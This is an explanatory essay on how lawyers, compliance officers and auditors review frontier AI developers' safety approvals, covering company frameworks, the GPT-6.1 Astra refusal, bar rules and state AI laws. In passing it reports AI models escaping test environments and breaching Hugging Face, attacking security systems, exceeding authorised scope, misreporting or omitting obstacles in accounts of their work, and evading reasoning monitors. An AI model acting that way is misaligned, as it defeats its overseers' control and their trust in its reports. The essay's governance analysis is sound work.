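# Legal and compliance review of frontier AI developers' internal safety approvals

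## How frontier AI developers approve models, and who reviews the approval

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before such a company trains a model further, lets its own staff work with it or releases it to customers, people inside the company decide whether the model is safe enough for that step. Each company has written its own rules for this decision, called the safety approval, in a safety framework that sets out the dangers it tests for, the protections it wants in place and who decides. Neither the United States nor the European Union licenses models before release, so the company's own approval is usually the last one a model needs.

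Lawyers, compliance officers and auditors advise on the approval decision, check it against rules or test the controls behind it, and some of them sign a statement about it. Banks and drug makers have employed people for such work for decades, but it is newer in AI. AI companies' safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that legislators in California, New York and the European Union then used them as a foundation for law. A reviewer who once checked a company against its own promises may now be checking it against a statute, but the company that pays for the review still profits from releasing the model.

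### From risk assessment to release at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of capability, each with two thresholds: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it significantly amplifies existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. A model with High capability must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability must also have them during development.

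The procedure starts with technical staff, who run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel that judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper research before deciding. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a narrower release.

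OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. It can make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees both leadership and the group. The committee can see the process, demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. However, releases do not need the committee's consent, so the board's check depends on directors asking in time to act.

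OpenAI's approval of GPT-6 Astra in late summer 2026 is an example of this procedure. In July, OpenAI models being tested broke out of their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed parts of Astra's development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, documents what followed.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws in a browser component, all made public between June and August. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also took over a hardened web browser. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its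 models to do so.

The evidence on safeguards had to cover both people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions on its own. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers also set traps to see whether a model facing a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56 percent of tests, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the standard in its framework.

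That standard sets no numerical threshold. Other layers, such as classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, have to catch the 8.5 percent of requests that Astra did not refuse. Someone then has to judge whether all the layers together are enough. The chief executive approves that judgement, and any later reviewer has to find a way to examine it.

OpenAI has since added steps. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, when the company trains and tests the model in sealed-off computer environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when customers get it. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Before employees may use it, for instance, it must pass a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, which OpenAI's safety overview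 of GPT-6 Astra describes as a blocking alignment evaluation.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have long relied on them. OpenAI's safety cases are at an early stage. In September, the company called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in those industries, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

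The November text is less strict than the framework about the advisory group's role. In 2025, the group was to review every deployment the framework covered. OpenAI now writes that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the group and overseen by the board committee. The wording may only be informal, but a compliance officer who had to certify that the group reviewed every model would want to know which version is binding.

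Approval for internal use may come to matter more than approval for release. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying a report by the news outlet Axios, reports that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think certain unreleased models may never reach the public, and describes debates over keeping future models inside the laboratories. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house does not remove its risks. If a model stays in-house, the developer never makes a release decision, so reviewers have only the earlier approvals to examine.

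### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic organises its approval around a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. The report covers all publicly released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than their predecessors. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

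Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the development or release plans based on it may go ahead. After approving, they send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that elects directors. The directors therefore receive the staff's objections without having to ask, but after the decision has been made.

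As an exception, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report when a major part of the case for going ahead is the argument that the model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same risk. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, says publicly what it is doing and stays more protective than the rival. The framework does not require a separate board vote in that case.

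Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and is among the people who receive staff reports of breaches. Anthropic partly offsets this concentration of roles by letting staff report to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and by requiring that a complaint about the officer reach at least one director.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what the two executives sign off on. The part on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, consists of eight numbered claims with supporting arguments. One claim is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and another is that severe misalignment of an unknown and pervasive kind is "very unlikely". The report also has a section on the review before internal deployment and one in which Claude, Anthropic's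 own model, reviews the risk assessment. A lawyer or auditor reading such a document will find an argument about degrees of probability and few items to check off.

The policies that reviewers check approvals against also change. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if one developer paused, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace. Anthropic had issued four more versions by July. Anthropic (2026) lists what most of them changed. The April revision, for example, gave the Trust power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewer. Anyone who certifies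 that Anthropic followed its policy therefore has to specify which version it followed and on what date.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on committees to approve models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rely on officers. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, and Google makes the model generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance function" finds the case adequate. The February 2025 version gave examples of such bodies, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Outsiders will find it harder to identify who accepted a given risk at Google than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

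### A refusal: GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies announce approvals with every launch but seldom announce refusals. OpenAI announced a refusal on 28 September 2026, when it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had approved weeks earlier. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model fell short in staying within the scope of what users had authorised and in how it told users about the work it had done. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, the tendency to stop at every obstacle, but Jain describes a trade-off because a model that pushes on may exceed its permission.

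*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

The refusal is good evidence that the internal process can stop a commercially important product, but weaker evidence about how the process works. Neither news report identifies the person or body that refused. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee would make the decision on the advisory group's recommendation. The stated reasons do not include any of the three capabilities that the framework tracks. They fit better with its safeguards against a misaligned model, one of which is that the model reliably follows its instructions. A model with Critical cyber skills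 that exceeds its permissions is an obvious danger. This reading is plausible, but OpenAI has not published reasoning that would confirm it.

Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card (the safety document that accompanies a launch), quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the AI commentator thezvi, the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better, in some tests, at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. The failure to report obstacles resembles one of the grounds for refusing GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may well have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but the quoted comparison is with GPT-6, so it does not show how much the model had to improve or whether OpenAI applied the same standard.

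According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it launched the model, days before its rival Anthropic was due to list on the stock market. The people who approved GPT-6.2 therefore had strong reasons to want it approved. None of this suggests that money decided the matter, but reviewers are there to check decisions made under such pressure.

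### Four kinds of review

People use "review" and "audit" loosely for four activities that are meant to answer different questions and are done on behalf of different people or bodies.

Technical evaluators test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. They are engineers and subject experts, mostly employees of the developer, and they work for the people who decide whether to approve the model. At OpenAI, their reports go through the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive. When a developer hires outside testers, they too work on its commission.

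Lawyers who review a decision assess whether it is lawful and what liability it could bring. Their client is the company, not the chief executive who asks for the advice or the public that bears the risk. A lawyer can conclude that a release is lawful without having a view on whether it is wise.

Compliance officers check whether the company followed the law and its own framework. They too act for the company, normally under its management, though some can go directly to the board. Auditors test whether the controls work in practice and issue a conclusion. Internal auditors report to the board. The company usually pays its external auditors, but they write for outsiders who will rely on their conclusions.

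Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy shows how differently a compliance reviewer and an engineer can see the same lapse. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the deadline. A compliance reviewer would count this as a breach, but it would hardly interest an engineer. Anthropic also disclosed that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A compliance reviewer could have recorded those tests as done, while an engineer would have worried that they understated the model's ability. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk.

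The Astra case is similar. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 the company was still rewriting the document and had already found that Astra might have reached Critical, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. An evaluator could assess Astra's safeguards without considering the order of events, but a compliance officer would have to consider it and decide whether "expect" amounts to a commitment. A lawyer would ask whether a regulator could treat the published sentence as a false statement, and an auditor would ask whether OpenAI has any control that catches such slips.

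OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document that explains how the company meets its legal duties, provides for continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether risk management follows the framework. It also puts the legal department in charge of updating the framework, including deciding which updates it needs, so OpenAI's lawyers help write the standard against which the company later measures itself. For each model, OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail, which gives any reviewer specific reasoning to check.

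External checks also need to be named carefully, because they cover different things. OpenAI's external audits under SOC 2, a standard for service companies' controls, cover information security, not the safety approval. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it followed its main procedural commitments. This is an external compliance review, and it expressly excludes substantive outcomes. Anthropic's external review of Risk Reports does cover substance, and the reviewer comments publicly on the reasoning, including any disagreements. This is closer to peer review than to an audit. Anthropic's policy requires it only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, or when the Trust requests it.

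### The laws behind the review

Legislators have now attached penalties to parts of this system. The American laws measure models by the number of computing operations used to train them, and place most duties on large companies.

| Law | Coverage | Start date | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
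| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same thresholds as California | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |
| European Union, AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

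Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also uses computing power and revenue to determine which developers it covers, and adds a requirement for external audits. In Europe, a voluntary Code of Practice accompanies the AI Act, and developers that follow it can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

Large developers now keep a second set of documents because of the statutes. OpenAI uses its governance framework to meet California's law and the European code, and keeps the *Preparedness Framework* for its own practices, which are sometimes stricter. The two documents can define catastrophic risk differently. One American company in the OpenAI group is responsible for compliance in California, while an Irish subsidiary, whose board oversees the risks for European purposes, is responsible for compliance with the code. Anthropic also handles statutory definitions in documents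 separate from its scaling policy. A reviewer therefore needs to establish first which company, document and definition apply to a given approval.

Congress has passed no statute on frontier developers' safety approvals, so the binding American rules come from the states. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order does not itself suspend them.

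## What a sign-off states

The file on an approved model may contain several sign-offs, which can mean different things. A lawyer may have concluded that the release breaks no law, a compliance officer that staff took every required step, and an evaluator that the tests support the safety case. The chief executive's sign-off then records the decision to go ahead. Someone who hears only that the model was "signed off" may assume the release had support that nobody gave.

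A sign-off is a reviewer's recorded statement that a safety approval meets a named standard. Others need the record to check who made the statement and the standard to judge whether it was true. In practice, people use "sign-off" for four different statements.

| Statement | Who can make it | What a listener may infer | What a listener may not infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is lawful" | A lawyer | On the facts the lawyer had, the step breaks no law | That the facts were right, or that the model is safe |
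| "This follows our framework" | A compliance officer; auditors can test it | Staff did what a particular version of the framework requires | That the framework asks for enough |
| "The evidence supports the safety claim" | Technical evaluators, inside or outside the company | The tests and arguments justify the conclusion, at the confidence stated | That dangers nobody tested for are absent |
| "I accept the remaining risk" | An executive or board with authority to decide | Someone answerable chose to go ahead | That the risk is small, or that the reviewers agreed |

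A sign-off can state that a release is lawful, that staff followed every step, or that the tests were strong enough to support the claim. Evidence can show that any of these statements is false. "I accept the remaining risk" is a decision, so it cannot be false, but it can be reckless or made by someone without the authority to do so. Strictly speaking, that decision is the safety approval, and the other three statements are sign-offs on it.

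One statement can be true while another is false. Anthropic's late round of tests, for example, broke its policy without necessarily weakening its evidence.

Reviewers also have to rely on one another. At OpenAI, a compliance officer can confirm that the Safety Advisory Group received a Safeguards Report, but needs the evaluators' judgement to say that the safeguards were sufficient. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a lawyer there also has to find out whether a release followed the framework before calling it lawful. A careful sign-off therefore states whose findings it depends on.

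### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

A dispute at OpenAI about what its lawyers had said became public in May 2026. Elon Musk, an early funder, had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. On 6 May the jury saw a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

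Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new GPT model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, the internal panel that reviewed models before release. TechYes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026) reports that she then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Murati testified that what Kwon said and what Altman said were "not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No".

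In court, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When the lawyer said that business associates had called Altman deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that. Neither answer deals with the supposed legal clearance, and OpenAI does not appear to have answered the claim publicly either.

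Murati spoke under oath and had checked Altman's account at the time, so her testimony is serious evidence that the legal department had not said what Altman reported. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, since he could have misunderstood Kwon. Murati now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, and Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI, so both had interests of their own. Murati said her criticism was entirely about management.

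There was no sign-off here under the definition above. Murati heard a second-hand report of a legal opinion, and there is no written one mentioned in the published testimony. The supposed opinion, "the model does not need to go through the board", concerned only the scope of an internal rule, so it belongs under "this follows our framework". Even if Kwon had said exactly that, he would have expressed no view on whether the model was safe. But a statement like that from the legal department could easily have ended the discussion. A short signed note giving the rule, the lawyer's reading of it and the facts about the model would have let Murati see at once whether Altman was right.

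Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the same trial that a test release in India went ahead without the safety board's approval. A false or garbled sign-off leaves a statement that someone can check, as Murati did, but a missing one may leave no record, which makes it harder for a reviewer to find. A compliance officer who reads only the approvals on file will not see the gap. The officer has to start from a list of everything the company made available, including small tests and releases through partners, and look for an approval to match each item.

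### What a lawyer may say

The American Bar Association, the main national body for American lawyers, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. States adapt them into their own binding rules. Several of the Model Rules determine what a lawyer can state in a sign-off and what others may infer from it.

Rule 2.1 requires lawyers to exercise independent professional judgement and give candid advice. If a safety framework has two plausible readings and only one allows the release, the lawyer has to explain both, even if managers don't want to hear it. The rule also permits lawyers to raise moral, economic, social and political considerations, so a general counsel may tell the chief executive that a release is lawful but a bad idea. But the rule does not generally oblige the lawyer to say so, and someone who reads "no legal objection" cannot tell whether the lawyer considered the danger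 to the public at all. The official comment to the rule recognises that some questions belong to other professions. For example, a lawyer who needs to know whether a model can work on its own for days should get the answer from an evaluator.

Rule 1.2(d) forbids lawyers to advise or help a client to do something they know is criminal or fraudulent. It expressly allows them to discuss the legal consequences of a plan and to help a client make a good-faith effort to work out what the law means. So a lawyer may tell a developer that its framework probably permits a release and that a regulator might disagree.

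The rule does not cover most breaches of a frontier developer's own safety framework, because they are usually neither crimes nor frauds, even where they bring a civil penalty. California's version, Rule 1.2.1, also covers conduct that the lawyer knows violates "any law", so a California lawyer who knows that a release would breach the framework, and therefore state law, may not help with it. But a lawyer who honestly thinks the framework is ambiguous does not know that the release would breach it.

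Ordinary legal advice is for the client, and outsiders have little basis for relying on it. Rule 2.3 covers evaluations that a lawyer prepares for someone else to use, such as a letter assuring an investor or regulator that a developer follows its framework. The lawyer must reasonably believe that the evaluation is compatible with the duties owed to the client, and the client must give informed consent first if the evaluation is likely to materially harm its interests. Under the comment to the rule, the report should describe any limits on the investigation that matter to the conclusion, such as records the company withheld. Readers can expect more from such a letter than from the phrase "our lawyers approved this", although the client still chose the lawyer and agreed to the evaluation.

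Rule 4.1 bars lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to outsiders while representing a client. According to the rule's comment, a lawyer can also break it by endorsing someone else's statement that the lawyer knows is false, or by telling a misleading half-truth. If an evaluator reported that a model failed a test and the lawyer writes to a regulator that "the model underwent all required tests", that sentence may break the rule even if it is accurate. The rule also sometimes requires a lawyer to disclose a fact to avoid assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids it.

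Rule 8.4(c) is broader and treats any conduct involving dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation as professional misconduct, whoever the listener is. It would therefore cover a general counsel who misled a colleague about a safety review. Rule 8.4(a) also prohibits lawyers from violating these rules through other people, such as by drafting a false statement for a press officer to deliver.

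Bar rules do not bind an executive who is not a lawyer. By Murati's account, Altman misreported what the lawyers had said. Of the two men, only Kwon was subject to bar rules, and nothing in her account suggests that Kwon broke them. But a lawyer who discovers that an executive is misquoting legal advice may have a duty to report it to someone higher in the company.

### False statements and broken frameworks

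State law also regulates the company's own statements, whichever employee writes them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, has the same two prohibitions as California's SB 53. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it implements and complies with its framework.

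These prohibitions correspond fairly closely to two kinds of sign-off. "The evidence supports the safety claim" is a statement about risk, and "this follows our framework" is a statement about compliance. The prohibitions clearly cover a published safety report or a letter to a regulator. It is less clear whether a purely internal sign-off counts as a statement by the developer, but this hardly matters once the company repeats it to outsiders.

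The prohibition on false statements about risk covers only catastrophic risk, which the Illinois text defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A false statement about a model's tendency to break into a few companies' servers might not violate this prohibition. The prohibition on false statements about the framework does not require a risk of that scale, so it may cover more statements.

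Neither prohibition applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was also reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes a claim without having looked at the test results may be acting in good faith, but hardly reasonably. A claim that looks reasonable on paper is not made in good faith if the person making it saw a contrary finding and left it out. Records of sign-offs can help the developer here, since they show what its reviewers knew and when.

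The Illinois text also makes a company's failure to comply with its own framework a separate violation, even if the company never says anything false about it. California does the same. In Illinois, the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The good-faith exception covers statements but not breaches of the framework.

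The penalties apply to the company, not to the person who signed. They also apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk violates the Illinois act but faces no fine under its penalty section. The act does require one individual's signature, from the lead outside auditor who certifies the results of the yearly audit.

### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that describes itself as an AI industry watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking California's law several times. Its February 2026 complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had announced it as the first OpenAI model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI released it with monitoring, restricted access to its more advanced abilities and other protections against misuse. The Midas Project said that the framework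 also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. According to Fortune (2026), the company said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

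OpenAI's defence requires both a legal reading of the text and a technical finding about the model. Lawyers can argue that the safeguards depend on autonomy, but only evaluators can say how autonomous the model is. Altman's announcement shows how easily such distinctions get lost. He said that the model "hits" High, which is a claim about evidence, whereas OpenAI's safety report said that the company was treating the model as High as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that it had reached the threshold.

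Counsel's favourable reading of an ambiguous framework can be a defence or the violation itself, depending on the charge. If the state accused OpenAI of falsely claiming to have followed its framework, a sincere and plausible reading would be a good defence, particularly if the lawyers had written it down before the release, considered the stricter reading and relied on a documented finding about autonomy. If the state instead accused OpenAI of failing to follow the framework, the court would have to decide what the text required. If it preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's good faith might reduce the penalty but would not undo the breach, which the lawyers' advice would have caused.

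No court appears to have decided how to read an ambiguous safety framework. In contract disputes, courts often interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it. That principle would count against OpenAI, which drafted the document and could have written "only in conjunction with" from the start. In OpenAI's favor, courts are reluctant to punish people under rules that did not give them fair warning. I find that argument less convincing for a developer than for an ordinary defendant, since the developer wrote the rule.

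Both answers have drawbacks. If any plausible reading by the company's own lawyers were enough, a framework would bind the developer only when the developer wanted it to. But if courts read every unclear sentence strictly, developers would have a reason to promise less or to use vaguer terms. A middle course is to consider when the interpretation was published. A reading that OpenAI had published months before it had a model to release would deserve more trust than one that appeared in the same document as the release it justified. The Illinois text requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An interpretation that removes a safeguard readers thought was mandatory comes close to a modification, and a cautious lawyer would advise treating it as one.

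The technical half of the defence also has to be checked again for each model. In July, after OpenAI's experimental models had broken into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard. The attack shows that developers cannot safely reuse the claim "lacks long-range autonomy" from one sign-off to the next, though it does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, because different models were involved.

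The Midas Project's September analysis leaves less room for interpretation. It alleges at least three violations in 2026 and concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May to meet its legal duties. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI is to assign a tier from one to three that determines the protections. The safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers.

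OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the *Preparedness Framework*, under which it had assessed these models, the foundation of its approach, and said the governance framework explains how its practices align with regulation. This explanation might work for cybersecurity, where the two documents overlap, but it works less well for loss of control, which the Midas Project points out the *Preparedness Framework* does not assess as a separate category.

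If OpenAI assigned the missing tiers but kept them internal, it followed that part of its framework, and the dispute is about what it had to publish. If it never assigned them, it did not do what the framework says, and it is hard to see which ambiguous phrase a lawyer could rely on. A compliance officer with access to the files could quickly find out which happened, but The Midas Project has only the published documents, and California does not require an outside audit that would look further. Legislators removed an audit requirement from the bill shortly before it passed, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, which predicted that catching violations would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up.

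### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, mainly under laws older than SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials had said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute.

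Much of the complaint nevertheless concerns whether OpenAI's safety statements were true. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies. By OpenAI's own count, which the complaint cites, its agents escaped its control more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company gave Bonta's office this figure but refused to provide details of every incident.

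OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published and to its stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

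The choice of law affects what has to be checked before anyone signs off on a public statement. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state generally has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived, so a company can lose even if it believed what it said. SB 53's good-faith exception does not apply to such a claim. Before a lawyer clears a sentence such as "we test our models under constant oversight", someone therefore has to find out whether the monitoring was running, even if the company believes it was. The penalties are smaller than under SB 53, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports, but the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and wants the court to order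 changes in how it works.

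## Whose interests a company's lawyer serves

Lawyers owe their main duties to their client, so a lawyer who thinks a planned release is dangerous cannot simply side with the people it might hurt. How much the lawyer may do to protect them depends on who the client is.

Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023), a lawyer who works for an organisation "represents the organization acting through its duly authorized constituents". Constituents are the people who act for the organisation or own it, such as directors, employees and shareholders. A general counsel normally follows the chief executive's instructions, because the chief executive has authority to speak for the company. But the client is the company, so if its interests conflict with the chief executive's, the lawyer's duty is to the company.

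The same applies to everyone else on the staff. Suppose an engineer tells a company lawyer that the team skipped a safety test. If the lawyer should realize that the company's interests conflict with the engineer's, Rule 1.13(f) requires the lawyer to explain who the client is. The comments to the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13*, a state version close to the national model, add that the lawyer should warn the engineer that the company's lawyer cannot represent them.

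The public is not a constituent of the company. Its lawyers owe outsiders a few duties, such as not lying to them, but no general duty to protect them from the company's lawful decisions.

### The duty to report up

Rule 1.13(b) requires a lawyer to take a problem to someone above the people who caused it only when several conditions are all met.

The lawyer must know what is going on. Suspicion is not enough, although the North Carolina comments say that a lawyer "cannot ignore the obvious". California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, requires less. A lawyer there must know what the person is doing, but it is enough that the lawyer reasonably should know that the conduct is unlawful and likely to harm the company. Never having looked up SB 53 is therefore a poor excuse for a California lawyer. The conduct must also relate to the lawyer's own work for the company, so a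 lawyer who drafts office leases has no duty under this rule about a safety test that a colleague happens to mention.

The rule covers two kinds of violation. One is a breach of a legal duty owed to the company, such as an officer hiding test results from the directors. The other is a breach of law for which the company may be held responsible. This second kind includes a large developer skipping a test promised in its safety framework, because that breaks California law. The rule may not apply when a small developer does the same, since it has usually broken only its own promise.

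The violation must also be "likely to result in substantial injury to the organization", and a violation can harm the public without doing that. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, in less than eight minutes. A lawyer could reasonably decide that such a penalty alone is not a substantial injury, but lawsuits, lost customers or a European fine could be. A fine of three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year would be about $1 billion.

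The word "likely" also excludes serious but improbable harms. If a breach of the framework creates a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe, the catastrophe is not likely, however many people it would kill. The lawyer would have to find a more probable injury to the company, such as a regulator discovering the breach.

If all the conditions hold, the lawyer must refer the matter to higher authority, unless the lawyer reasonably believes that the company's interest does not require it. Under the North Carolina comments, the matter can end with the lawyer's correction if someone has innocently misunderstood the law and accepts that correction. If the person persists, the lawyer has to go higher, and in a serious or urgent case the lawyer may have to do so without speaking to the person first. At a frontier developer, the matter would usually go from a product lawyer to the general counsel, then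 to the chief executive and finally to the board, which is ordinarily the highest authority. Rule 1.13(c) covers what a lawyer may tell outsiders if the board refuses to act.

A chief executive cannot formally end the matter by firing the lawyer. A lawyer who reasonably believes they were fired for reporting up must still make sure the board learns of the dismissal.

Murati's testimony about Altman shows why the conditions matter. Suppose a general counsel learns that the chief executive has told a colleague, wrongly, that the legal department exempted a model from safety review. Before 2026, skipping that review would probably have broken no statute, so the lawyer would have had to argue that the misstatement breached the chief executive's duty to the company and was likely to injure the company. Today a large developer's lawyer in California could point to SB 53 if the developer's framework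 required the review.

### Lawyers for listed companies

Lawyers for companies that sell shares to the public must follow additional rules. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to set minimum standards for these lawyers. The SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003), usually called Part 205, also make the company the client, but weaker evidence is enough to require a report.

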